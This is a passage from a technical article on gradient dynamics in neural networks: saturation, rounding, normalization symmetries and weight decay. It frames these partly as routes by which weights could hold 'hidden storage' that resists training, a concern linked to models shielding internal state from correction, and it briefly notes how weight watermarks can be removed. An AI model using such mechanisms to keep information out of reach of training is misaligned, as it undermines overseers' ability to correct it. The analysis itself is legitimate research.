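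The query and key weights affect the loss only through the scores. *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (2023) uses the chain rule to show that the gradients of both matrices contain the softmax derivative as a factor. *Echo* (2026) proves that the gradient at the query is exactly zero when the attention is exactly one-hot, with a weight of 1 on one key and 0 on the others.

The gradient for the value and output weights has no such factor. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) derives the gradient for the product of these two matrices in a simple attention model as the output error times the attention-weighted sum of the input vectors. In a saturated head, that sum is the attended token's vector at full size. Training therefore continues to adjust what the head copies from that token's position, while the query and key weights, which determine the position,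 barely change.

### Saturation on every training token

The gradient of W_Q and W_K is an average over all training tokens, so a head that is saturated on almost all of them can still learn from the rest. Suppose the gap between the top two scores is 10 on nearly all tokens, but the two scores are tied on one token in ten thousand. The softmax slope for a tie is 0.25, so these rare tokens add 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to the average slope, more than half as much as the saturated tokens combined. If the usual gap is 20, the ties contribute about 12,000 times as much as the saturated tokens.

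The gap that counts as saturated also grows with the number of keys. For a top score that exceeds all the others by at least Δ, *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) gives the bound

1 − p₁ ≤ (T − 1)e^(−Δ)

where T is the number of keys. At a gap of 10, the other keys can hold up to 4.3 per cent of the attention if there are 1,000 keys. With 100,000 keys, all of the others exactly 10 below the top, the top key receives only 18 per cent. Matching the two-key case at that length takes a gap of about 21.5. A head that is saturated on short texts may therefore regain a gradient when developers extend training to longer ones.

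Attention can stay spread over several keys as the weights grow, rather than becoming one-hot. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) defines saturated attention as the limit for very large weights, in which keys with exactly tied top scores share the attention evenly. The softmax still has a substantial slope between tied keys with different values.

### When rounding makes a small gradient zero

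Computers store each value with a limited number of binary digits. The 32-bit format keeps 23 digits after the leading one, and bfloat16, a common format for training large models, keeps 7. Both formats can represent numbers as small as about 10⁻³⁸, but they are much coarser near 1. The largest bfloat16 number below 1 is about 0.996.

Suppose a program stores the output y = σ(z) and later computes the slope as y(1 − y). Once y has rounded to 1, the slope is exactly zero. The value of z at which this happens depends on where the program rounds. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, examine the standard softmax, in which the program rounds the sum 1 + e^(−z) before dividing. Rounding only the final output gives slightly higher thresholds.

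| Format | Slope is zero above, if the sum is rounded | Slope is zero above, if only the output is rounded |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 17.3 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 37.4 |

On the negative side, the computed slope stays nonzero over a much wider range. At z = −20 the output is 2 × 10⁻⁹, which either format can store, and rounding 1 − y to 1 barely changes the slope. The computed slope vanishes only near z = −88, where the output itself is too small to store. Computing the slope as σ(z)σ(−z) would preserve it on the positive side as well.

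In attention, this asymmetry means that rounding removes only part of the gradient. For the same two keys, with a gap of 20 in 32-bit arithmetic and an error signal of 1, the exact score gradients are 1.03 × 10⁻⁸ for the first key and −1.03 × 10⁻⁸ for the second. After rounding, p₁ is 1 and the output is exactly 3, so the first gradient becomes zero. The second is still −1.03 × 10⁻⁸, because the format can store a number as small as p₂. The query and key weights then receive a gradient that points in the wrong direction. That gradient disappears only when the gap reaches about 88.

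Low precision can even create false gradients, so it doesn't reliably keep attention weights from changing. Qiu and Yao studied a known failure in which a 12-layer GPT-2 model, trained in bfloat16 with a fast attention algorithm, runs normally for several thousand steps before its loss explodes. They traced the failure to rounding errors in the head's output o. Since o appears in the formula for the score gradients, these errors produced false gradients for the query weights. The errors tended to have the same sign, so they accumulated from step to step. When Qiu and Yao computed o in 32-bit precision and left everything else in bfloat16, training was stable.

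### Softmax Collapse at the output

A classifier or language model usually ends in another softmax, which converts its final scores into probabilities. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) shows that rounding in this softmax can stop a network from improving. The paper studies grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and learns to handle new examples only much later.

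For one training example, let the margin m be the score of the correct class minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other scores. The loss and its slope with respect to the correct score are

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

slope = −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m))

When m passes the threshold for the sum in the table above, standard software returns exactly zero for both. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse. The gradients for the wrong classes stay small but nonzero, as the second key's did in the attention example, so gradient descent can still change the network's weights.

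In their main experiments, Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. Test accuracy stopped rising when a large share of the training examples had collapsed, which happened earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. Replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly prevented the collapse, and the network then generalized without weight decay. They also took a network that was still improving and removed the gradients of the correct classes at epoch 6,000. It stopped improving, so losing this part of the gradient is enough to explain the stall.

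The margins grow because a network that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower its loss by scaling up all its scores. Prieto and colleagues found that after this point the updates to the output layer lined up closely with its weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9. Weight decay pulls in the opposite direction, which helps explain why grokking usually needs it.

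They also found that rounding can freeze a weight even when its gradient is not zero. A 32-bit weight of 1 does not change if the update is smaller than about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Under plain gradient descent, the share of updates lost this way rose steeply as the gradients shrank. Adam mostly avoids the problem because it enlarges small gradients.

A collapsed network's parameters may soon start changing again under Adam. When weight decay or the leftover gradients push a few examples back below the threshold, their gradients return, and Adam takes a very large step because the preceding gradients were so small. Barron and colleagues describe one network that reached 61 per cent test accuracy before such a step cut it to 23 per cent. The same network went on to reach 85 per cent with a version of the loss that never adds e^(−m) to 1. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) also attributes these spikes to rounding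 and removes them by computing only the loss in 64-bit precision.

All of this evidence comes from small networks that can memorize their training sets. Barron and colleagues say that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. When Prieto and colleagues used their replacement softmax in the loss of a small language model, its top-5 accuracy fell from 60.5 to 51.9 per cent, so there is no sign that collapse had been limiting that model's performance. The threshold also depends on numerical precision. In bfloat16 it is 5.5, which corresponds to a probability of only 99.6 per cent, and a language model can easily assign that to a predictable word, whereas the 32-bit threshold requires an error probability below one in ten million.

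### Growing scores and collapsing entropy

Attention becomes saturated when its scores grow, and researchers have studied this growth mainly because it can ruin a training run. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, measured how concentrated attention is by its entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

With two keys, attention has an entropy of 0.69 when it is split evenly and 0.0005 when the scores differ by 10. Zhai and colleagues prove that the lowest possible entropy falls exponentially as the largest singular value of the product of the query and key matrices grows. This value is the most the product can stretch any vector.

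When Zhai and colleagues doubled the default learning rate of a well-tuned image model, the attention entropy fell almost to zero and training diverged. They also made attention ten times sharper partway through training. Doing this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, made training unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, the model recovered but ended with lower accuracy. They leave open whether low entropy causes the instability.

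In their measurements, entropy collapse tended to come with large gradients, and in 18-layer translation models it occurred with no sign of vanishing gradients. This seems to contradict the softmax derivative. A likely explanation is that the gradient of the query weights also has the keys as a factor, and the gradient of the key weights has the queries. If every query and key doubles in length, the scores quadruple. A saturated token then contributes even less to the gradient, but a token with tied scores contributes twice as much, so a few tokens with tied scores can dominate. The entropy in these experiments is an average over positions, heads and examples, so it cannot show whether any single head was saturated on every token.

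In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the growth of attention scores in small language models by raising the learning rate. The scores grew because the queries and keys became longer, not because they became better aligned. The scores also grew in a variant of attention without a softmax, so saturation results from the growth rather than causing it. Every run in which the largest score exceeded 10,000 diverged. From the trend across model sizes, they predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed this threshold at a learning rate of 0.01, and the model diverged when they trained it.

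In another experiment, the largest attention score of a 10-million-parameter model was set directly. The loss began to worsen at a score of about 1,000, and at 10,000 the model did worse than one with no attention or feed-forward layers. With a moderate number of keys, a gap of 20 between scores is enough for saturation, so individual tokens can be deep in the flat region at scores far below those that worsen the loss.

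Wortsman and colleagues also found gradients close to zero outside attention. In a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a very high learning rate, the typical gradient in the first feed-forward layer fell to about the size of Adam's default ε, so the updates shrank. Reducing ε to 10⁻¹⁵ lowered the loss.

### How current models limit attention scores

Developers now often prevent extreme scores by design. The most direct method is query-key normalization, which rescales each query and key before the head computes its scores. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) gives the usual form for the query:

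q̂ = γ_q ⊙ q/RMS(q)

RMS(q) is the root mean square of the query's entries, and γ_q is a learned vector of scales. The key is normalized the same way, with its own γ_k.

Dividing by the RMS gives every query and key a length of √d. If all the learned scales are 1, no score can then exceed √d, which is 11.3 for a head of size 128. Two scores can differ by at most 22.6, when one key points in the same direction as the query and the other in the opposite direction. So normalization prevents scores in the thousands but still allows saturation, at least among a moderate number of keys. The learned scales can raise the limit. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) reports that the largest score of a normalized model rose slowly during training before levelling off, and attributes the rise to growth in these scales.

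Wortsman and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3 with this kind of normalization, while models without it diverged at much lower rates. With the normalization, attention scores no longer depend on the length of the raw queries and keys, so the query and key weights can be rescaled without changing the loss.

Normalization is awkward to combine with multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design that never builds the full keys while generating text. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (Anson and Aitchison, 2025) describes an alternative called QK-clip, which the developers of the Kimi K2 model introduced. After each optimization step, the training program checks each head's largest score S. If S exceeds a threshold τ, the program multiplies the head's query and key weights by √(τ/S). With τ = 100 and S = 400, it halves both matrices, which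 brings that score back to 100.

QK-clip changes the query and key weights regardless of their gradient, so it would still rescale the weights of a head whose attention is saturated on every token. But it preserves the direction of the weights, and attention can saturate well below the thresholds of 30 and 100 used for Kimi K2. In tests on models with about a billion parameters, Anson and Aitchison found that query-key normalization gave the best results overall, while QK-clip was unstable at the highest learning rate. The runs lasted only 5,000 steps. *QK-Normed MLA* has since adapted normalization to latent attention and reports lower scores than with QK-clip.

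Gemma 2, a Google model, instead passes each score z through a soft cap, c · tanh(z/c). According to *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026), c is 50 for attention scores and 30 for the final scores over the vocabulary. Two capped attention scores can still differ by almost 100, so the softmax can saturate completely. The cap itself also flattens for large scores, with a slope of 0.42 at a raw attention score of 50 and 0.001 at 200.

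A hard clip that limits attention scores to between -50 and 50 has a slope of exactly zero outside that range, just as a rectified unit does for negative inputs. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tested such a clip on texts of 1,024 tokens and found that it was almost never active.

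## Normalization and the directions it leaves free

Dead and saturated units lose their gradient because an activation function is flat, or nearly flat, at the current weights. Normalization creates a flat direction at every setting of the weights and on every input, because multiplying certain weight vectors by a positive number does not change what the network computes. The loss therefore has zero gradient along the length of such a vector, and the network cannot use the length to store information. However, the longer the vector, the more slowly gradient descent changes its direction, and a very long vector hardly turns at all.

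### Batch, layer and RMS normalization

A normalization layer rescales a group of numbers to a standard size. In batch normalization, the group is one unit's pre-activations on all the examples in a training batch. The layer subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and a learned offset β:

ẑ = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

Suppose a unit's pre-activations on three examples are 1, 2 and 3. The mean is 2 and σ is 0.82, so with γ = 1 and β = 0 the layer outputs −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Doubling the unit's weights turns the pre-activations into 2, 4 and 6. The mean and σ also double, so the outputs stay the same. Any bias the unit adds before normalization has no effect, since subtracting the mean removes it.

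Layer normalization applies the same formula to all of a layer's pre-activations for a single example or token. RMS normalization skips subtracting the mean and divides by the root mean square.

| Normalization | Group of numbers | Scale-invariant weights |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | one unit, all examples in a batch | each unit's weight vector |
| Layer | all units in a layer, one example | the layer's weights as a whole |
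| RMS | all units in a layer, one example | the layer's weights as a whole |

The last column follows from the grouping. Under layer or RMS normalization, doubling weights has no effect only if it is done to the whole layer. Doubling the weights of a single unit increases that unit's share of the total and changes every output of the layer.

With batch normalization, rescaling the weights during training leaves the outputs unchanged, because μ and σ change with the weights. After training, the network uses stored values of μ and σ, as van Laarhoven (2017) points out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*. Rescaling the weights without updating those values would then change the outputs.

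### Scale-invariant weights in transformers

Most current language models have fewer scale-invariant weights than this suggests, because they normalize each block's input rather than its output. In LLaMA, Meta's open language model, each token has a vector that starts as its embedding. Every attention and feed-forward block takes a normalized copy of this vector as input and adds its output to the original. The query, key, value, gate and up weights come after the normalization, so their size matters. Doubling a matrix that produces a block's output, such as the down weights, increases that block's share of the sum.

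One joint rescaling remains free, provided the model doesn't reuse its token embeddings to score the vocabulary at the end. Doubling those embeddings and all the matrices that write to the residual vector doubles the vector at every layer and leaves every normalized copy unchanged. A plain transformer therefore has a single free scale of this kind, whereas a batch-normalized image network has one for every filter.

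Additional normalization leaves more directions free. Query-key normalization, described earlier, makes each head's query and key matrices scale-invariant. Some designs also normalize a block's output before adding it to the token's vector, which makes the block's last matrix scale-invariant, along with the value or up weights that feed into it linearly. Weight standardization centres and rescales each unit's weight vector before use. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, needed weight standardization to make the individual units of a GPT-2 model scale-invariant for their measurements.

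### A gradient for some dead units

When a layer normalizes its pre-activations before a ReLU, a unit that never fires can still receive a gradient. For example, dividing the pre-activations −3 and 4 by the length of the vector they form, which is 5, gives −0.6 and 0.8, and the ReLU sets the first to zero. Raising the first pre-activation from −3 to −2.9 reduces the length to 4.94, so the second output rises from 0.80 to 0.81. The inactive unit thus affects the loss through the other unit's output, and its incoming weights receive a gradient. Its outgoing weights receive none, because its own output is zero.

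*Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proves this for RMS normalization and extends it to layer normalization. A dead unit's gradient is much smaller than a live unit's, but Adam largely cancels the difference in scale, so the dead unit has some chance of recovering. The usual transformer layout has no normalization between a feed-forward block's first matrix and its activation function, so this effect does not help the silent units that Voita and colleagues counted in OPT.

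### The gradient is perpendicular and shrinks with length

Both main properties of scale-invariant weights follow from the definition. Let f be the loss as a function of a weight vector w, and suppose that for every α > 0

f(αw) = f(w)

Differentiating both sides with respect to α, and then setting α to 1, gives

∇f(w) · w = 0

so the gradient is perpendicular to w. Differentiating with respect to w gives α∇f(αw) = ∇f(w), or

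∇f(αw) = ∇f(w)/α

so the gradient shrinks in proportion as the vector grows.

Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, use a toy loss with two weights, x²/(x² + y²), which depends only on the ratio of x to y. At (1, 1) the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (0.5, −0.5), which is perpendicular to (1, 1). At (100, 100) the loss is still 0.5, but the gradient is (0.005, −0.005).

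An SGD step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the first point to (0.95, 1.05), which turns the vector by about 2.9 degrees. The same step from (100, 100) turns it by only 0.00029 degrees. The turn is 10,000 times smaller because two factors of 100 multiply: the gradient is 100 times smaller, and a step of a given size turns a vector 100 times as long by a hundredth of the angle. If g̃ is the gradient that the vector would have at length 1, the turn per step is approximately

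η‖g̃‖/‖w‖²

The factor η/‖w‖² is the effective learning rate for SGD. For Adam, van Laarhoven derives η/‖w‖, because Adam's steps do not shrink when the gradient does. If the weight vector is 100 times longer, Adam turns it about 100 times more slowly. If the vector is so long that its gradients shrink to near Adam's constant ε, the slowdown becomes closer to that of SGD.

### Length and direction as places to store information

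These two parts of a scale-invariant vector resist change for different reasons. The length has no gradient, but it fails the *read* condition for hidden storage because no input, inside or outside the training data, makes the output depend on it. In this way it is like a unit that is silent on every possible input.

The vector's direction affects the output, so a network could use information stored there, and gradient descent could have stored it while the vector was still short. But a large length only delays later changes. If the loss is lower in a different direction, SGD keeps turning the vector toward it, though a turn that takes 1,000 steps at the original length takes 10 million at 100 times the length. This slowdown affects everything the vector encodes, including what the network still needs to learn.

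Lyle and colleagues demonstrated this slowdown with a small convolutional network. They assigned random labels to the CIFAR-10 images, trained the network to memorize them, and repeated this 500 times with new random labels. In a network with layer normalization, the weights grew, the gradients shrank and performance on later tasks declined. Resetting the weights to their initial length after each task, without changing their direction, kept the network learning as well as a freshly initialized one. The reset does not affect the outputs of a scale-invariant network, so the length alone must have caused the decline.

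The effect can be large in reinforcement learning, where developers often keep the learning rate constant and let the weights grow. When Lyle and colleagues held the weight lengths fixed in Rainbow, an agent that learns to play Atari games, it did worse in many games because growing weights no longer slowed its learning. An explicit schedule that lowered the learning rate about 60-fold, roughly in proportion to the usual growth in weight length, restored the lost performance.

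With such a schedule, agents with fixed lengths outperformed ordinary ones when learning a sequence of ten games twice. On the second round, the fixed-length agents learned about as well as new networks, while the standard agent did poorly on every game. A 400-million-parameter language model trained with fixed lengths also performed at least as well as the baseline. Fixing the lengths therefore does not hurt performance, provided that the learning rate makes up for their effect on learning speed.

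### Why the length changes without a gradient

A zero gradient along the length does not keep the length constant, because training takes steps of finite size. Each SGD step is perpendicular to w, so by Pythagoras' theorem

‖w_new‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²

In the toy example, the step from (1, 1) to (0.95, 1.05) raises the squared length from 2 to 2.005. Without weight decay, the length can only grow, but the growth slows as the vector gets longer because ‖g‖ shrinks.

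Weight decay multiplies the vector by 1 − ηλ at each step and so pulls the other way. When ηλ is small, the squared length loses about 2ηλ‖w‖² per step to decay and gains η²‖g̃‖²/‖w‖² from the gradient. The two balance when

‖w‖⁴ = η‖g̃‖²/(2λ)

With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and ‖g̃‖ = 1, the equilibrium length is about 3.2. The vector then turns by √(2ηλ) = 0.01 radians per step, or about 0.6 degrees. This angle doesn't depend on the gradient's size, because larger gradients also produce a longer vector.

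Li and colleagues solve the equation for the whole path. If the gradient noise stays about constant, the contribution of the initial value to ‖w‖⁴ shrinks by the factor e^(−4ηλt) after t steps. For the values above, 1/(4ηλ) is 5,000 steps. A vector that starts at twice its equilibrium length is 60 per cent too long after 5,000 steps, but only about 4 per cent too long after 23,000. One that starts at 100 times the equilibrium length needs about 92,000 steps to come within a fifth of it. With weight decay, neither a number encoded in the length nor the protection a large length gives the direction lasts through a long training run.

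To test this forgetting, Li and colleagues trained a 32-layer image network on CIFAR-10 under five random schedules of learning rate and weight decay. At epoch 500 they gave all the runs the same settings, and the runs then converged to similar weight lengths, effective learning rates and accuracies. In another test, they took networks that had reached equilibrium and disturbed them by dividing η by 10 and multiplying λ by 10, which keeps ηλ the same. The number of steps the networks needed to recover was almost proportional to 1/(ηλ), as the formula predicts.

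Equilibrium depends on a steady supply of gradients. Li and colleagues also trained a network on 1,000 images, using the full gradient, until it classified all of them correctly. The gradients became tiny, but weight decay kept shortening the weight vectors, and short vectors turn quickly. Eventually a step overshot and the loss jumped, and this kept happening until the researchers switched off weight decay. This is a problem for Hubinger's suggestion that training would not push a model with near-perfect loss in any direction, because in normalized networks with weight decay, low loss eventually makes the weights more sensitive to gradient steps.

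Before this work, van Laarhoven had shown that weight decay in a normalized network changes only the effective learning rate. It does not make the network's function simpler, which is the usual reason for using it. Quadrupling the weight decay should therefore make the best learning rate a quarter as large for SGD and half as large for Adam with the penalty inside the loss. Experiments with a small batch-normalized network on CIFAR-10 closely matched both predictions. When van Laarhoven reset every weight vector to length 1 after each update, the strength of the weight decay made almost no difference.

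### Equilibrium under AdamW

The calculation is different for AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its steps are not exactly perpendicular to w. Kosson and colleagues assume that random noise dominates the gradients, which makes the steps perpendicular on average. For a vector of C weights they find

equilibrium length = √(ηC/(2λ))

turn per step = √(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁))

Neither formula contains the gradient. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1, β₁ = 0.9 and 2,048 weights, the length settles at 3.2 and the vector turns by about 0.19 degrees per step. The contribution of the initial squared length shrinks by the factor e^(−2ηλt) after t steps, so it falls to 37 per cent after 5,000 steps, or after 50,000 steps if the learning rate is 0.0001.

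Kosson and colleagues measured these quantities in a ResNet-50 image network trained with SGD and momentum, and in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters trained with AdamW. In every scale-invariant layer, the rate of turning converged to the predicted value. The final layer of ResNet-50, which is not scale-invariant, turned more slowly. The units of GPT-2 without weight standardization are not scale-invariant either, but their rate was often still close to the prediction.

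Some training runs do not reach equilibrium. In a translation task, weight decay was too weak to have much effect before training ended. When the learning rate falls, the vectors are also longer than their equilibrium length near the end of the run, because decay cannot shorten them as fast as the equilibrium length falls. So their length still depends partly on earlier training, and their direction changes less at the end than the equilibrium formula predicts.

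### How ε makes the length slightly readable

Real normalization layers add a small constant ε to avoid dividing by zero, so they are not exactly scale-invariant. (Adam's ε is a separate constant.) For RMS normalization, let m be the mean square of the numbers z that enter the layer:

ẑ = γz/√(m + ε)

Adding ε shrinks the layer's output by the factor √(m/(m + ε)). Doubling the weights multiplies m by four and brings this factor closer to 1. With m = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, a common setting, doubling the weights increases the output by about 4 parts in a million. This change is detectable in 32-bit arithmetic but far too small for bfloat16, which has steps of roughly half a per cent.

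The length matters much more when the numbers entering the layer are tiny. If m is 10⁻⁵ on some input, the factor is 0.71, and doubling the weights raises it to 0.89, so the output grows by 26 per cent.

As a result, a length could in principle pass the read test, which it fails in the ideal case. Suppose m is near 1 on all the training data but near 10⁻⁵ on some unusual input. The output's sensitivity to the length is then about 10⁻⁵ on the training data, so the gradient along w is also small, but the sensitivity is about one half on the unusual input. With query-key normalization, such an input would be a token whose normalized vector lies almost entirely in directions that the query matrix ignores. A matrix with only one free scale could convey only one number this way, and the growth and decay described above would keep changing that number during training.

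### Key biases

A few parameters get no gradient because the softmax in attention ignores them. In some transformers, a head adds a learned bias vector b to every key. The score of key j is then

s_j = q · (k_j + b)/√d = q · k_j/√d + q · b/√d

The last term is the same for every key. Adding the same number to all the scores does not change a softmax, so b has no effect on the attention weights. The gradient of b is the sum of all the score gradients, multiplied by q/√d, and that sum is always zero. In exact arithmetic, b therefore stays unchanged under gradient steps of any size, unlike the length of a normalized vector, and only weight decay moves it. In practice, rounding can leave a small nonzero gradient, which Adam could magnify into steps of ordinary size.

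Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) proved in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* that the bias is redundant. To test this, they replaced attention biases with random numbers between −5 and 5 in versions of the language model RoBERTa-large trained for three classification tasks.

| Task | Original accuracy | Random key biases | Random query biases | Random value biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
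| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 96.4% | 96.4% | 70.1% | 49.1% |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 90.6% | 90.6% | 41.0% | 31.8% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 64.3% | 36.8% |

Changing the key biases altered the final hidden states of RoBERTa-large by no more than 0.00001, a difference that Namazifar and colleagues attribute to rounding. GPT-2 and RoBERTa models trained from scratch without key biases reached the same loss as models with them.

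A key bias can thus hold any value without affecting the network's output, except perhaps through rounding errors. Gradient descent cannot change it.

In many current models, key biases are not redundant. LLaMA and its successors use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. A key bias added before the rotation contributes a different amount to each score. For example, if q and b are both (1, 0), the bias adds 1 (before dividing by √d) for a key at the query's own position and −1 for a key half a turn away. Softmax doesn't cancel these differences, so the bias has a gradient and affects the output. Query-key normalization has a similar effect, because adding b changes the length of each key by a different amount.

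### Rescaling weights on either side of a unit

The remaining free directions in this section each involve several parameters, which have gradients of their own. One direction rescales a rectified unit, for example by doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights. The up and down weights of a SwiGLU unit can be rescaled in the same way, but its gate weights cannot, because scaling SiLU's input does not scale its output by the same factor.

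In an attention head without rotary embeddings, any invertible matrix P can multiply the query weights without changing the attention scores, if its inverse transpose multiplies the key weights. For a head of size 128, P has 16,384 free entries. Rotary embeddings restrict P to a rotation and a stretch for each pair of coordinates, which leaves 128 free numbers, according to the rule in Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*.

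Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, show that each of these symmetries would fix some combination of the parameters if training took infinitely small steps. They compare this to Noether's theorem in physics, which links symmetries to conserved quantities such as energy. Three kinds of symmetry each have a conserved quantity:

- Adding the same number to a set of weights just before a softmax does not change the loss. The sum of those weights is conserved.
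- Multiplying a normalized weight vector by a positive number does not change the loss. The vector's length is conserved.
- Rescaling the weights on either side of a rectified unit does not change the loss. The squared length of the incoming weights and bias minus that of the outgoing weights is conserved.

The live unit from the section on dead units illustrates the third. It has w = 2, b = −1 and v = 5, and on the training example x = 1 its gradients are 25, 25 and 5. The conserved quantity is w² + b² − v² = −20. A step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the parameters to 1.75, −1.25 and 4.95, and the quantity to −19.88. This change comes entirely from the size of the step, and ten steps of 0.001 would change the quantity by only about a tenth as much.

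Kunin and colleagues derive how finite steps and weight decay alter each quantity. Gradient steps of any size leave the sum of weights before a softmax unchanged, because every gradient is perpendicular to it, so only weight decay shrinks it. After t steps it is multiplied by e^(−ηλt), so with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 it takes 20,000 steps to fall to 37 per cent of its initial value. The squared length of a normalized vector follows the balance of growth and decay described earlier. For a rectified unit, the difference can move either way, depending on which side has the larger gradients. Kunin and colleagues tested all three predictions on VGG-16, an image network, over 100 training epochs, and the measured values matched almost perfectly. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) also makes the general point that a symmetry of the loss need not be a symmetry of the training process.

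### Gradient noise pushes the free directions toward fixed points

Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the noise in SGD pushes the parameters along the free direction toward one particular point, wherever they start. The proof covers a broad class of symmetries, including scaling and rescaling.

In a rectified unit, for example, the gradient with respect to the incoming weights is proportional to the outgoing weights, and vice versa. If the incoming weights are ten times too large and the outgoing weights ten times too small, the outgoing weights have much larger gradients. Noisy steps lengthen the side with larger gradients faster, so the outgoing weights catch up. The drift stops when the noise on the two sides balances. For a scale-invariant vector without weight decay, nothing counteracts the growth, so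 the length increases without limit.

Ziyin and colleagues trained deep networks without activation functions to classify handwritten digits. The intermediate layers converged to the same length even when they started with random, unequal lengths. In a two-layer network of the same kind, SGD reached the predicted balance, while full-gradient training from the same start ended more than ten times further from it. Full-gradient training with finite steps should also drift toward a fixed point, but they found that models reach such points far more easily with noise.

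The drift is slower with small learning rates and large batches, and it stops if the network fits every example perfectly, because the noise then vanishes. Ziyin and colleagues consider perfect fits irrelevant for large language models, which have far more training text than they can memorize. Their theory covers SGD but not Adam.

A value stored in the balance between a live unit's incoming and outgoing weights would therefore fade during long training with SGD, even though the loss does not depend on it. A dead unit's weights do not drift this way because they have no gradient noise.

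### Watermarks in the free directions

Someone with access to the weights can use these free directions to store information on purpose. Fernandez and colleagues developed a way for a company to mark each copy of a model that it distributes, so that it can trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it. For each block of the network, their program selects one of 256 transformations that leave the model's function unchanged, and this choice encodes one byte. They tried three kinds:

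- reordering the attention heads and the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks
- multiplying the learned scales of the normalization layers by some factors and dividing the next matrix by the same factors
- rotating pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys

In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the three together hold 160 bytes. Inserting any one kind of mark takes less than eight seconds and requires no training.

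The company needs the original weights to read the mark. Its program applies all 256 transformations to each original matrix and selects the result closest to the matrix in the leaked copy. Fernandez and colleagues recovered every byte after fine-tuning a marked model for three epochs, and also after setting half the weights to zero. Rounding the weights to 3 bits caused many errors when the program compared only 100 rows of each matrix, but hardly any when it compared whole matrices.

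Fine-tuning had only a short time to alter the weights, so this result does not contradict the drift that Kunin and Ziyin and their colleagues describe. A reordering should also last longer than a rescaling, because gradient descent treats all orders alike and does not tend to restore the original one. However, the comparison would fail once training had changed the weights beyond recognition.

Deliberate removal is much easier. Anyone who knows the method can apply new transformations of the same kinds, or rewrite the weights in a standard form, without affecting the model's performance. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that the company could still recognize the model as its own afterward but could not identify the customer. For this reason, *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) bases its mark on the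 product of the queries and keys, which stays the same when the two change in compensating ways.

The 160 bytes meet two of the three conditions for hidden storage. A program outside the network writes them, and they survive further training, at least for a while. But the network cannot read them, because every marked copy computes the same function as the original, up to rounding.

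## How ordinary training moves or erases shielded weights

Besides the gradient of the loss on the current batch, a training step includes weight decay, the optimizer's running averages from earlier batches, and the rounding of the result to a number the computer can store. Each of these three can change a weight whose current gradient is zero, or cancel a change that would otherwise happen. Changes in earlier layers, described above, alter a silent unit's inputs but not its weights.

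### The half-life of an unused weight

If a weight's gradient is zero at every step, AdamW reduces to

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ

With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, each step removes 0.003 per cent of the weight. After t steps the weight is about e^(−ηλt) times its initial value, so it halves in

t = ln 2/(ηλ) = 0.693/0.00003 ≈ 23,100 steps

After 100,000 steps, 5 per cent of the weight remains. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which slows the decay. If η falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero over 100,000 steps, 22 per cent remains. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) describes AdamC, a variant that also lowers λ in proportion to η so that normalized weight vectors keep a constant equilibrium length. Under AdamC with the same schedule, an unused weight would keep 37 per cent of its value.

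The effect of a given λ depends on the decay rule. The figures above follow the convention in PyTorch's *AdamW* documentation, where each step subtracts ηλθ from a weight θ. At the default settings of η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, an unused weight has a half-life of 69,300 steps. In Loshchilov and Hutter's notation, λ alone is the fraction removed at each step, so λ = 0.1 would halve an unused weight within seven steps.

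Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this rule in *Spec2Weights* for weights whose input is zero on every training example. Under SGD or AdamW, the final value of such a weight is its initial value multiplied by a factor that depends only on the optimizer's settings, so it contains nothing learned from the data. They trained a network on dates from 1900 to 2099 to predict the day of the week, with a separate input for each possible digit of the century. On dates from other centuries, its accuracy was 6.7 to 15.4 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent for guessing. A version that received the century as a single number did no better, so the untrained weights were not the only obstacle.

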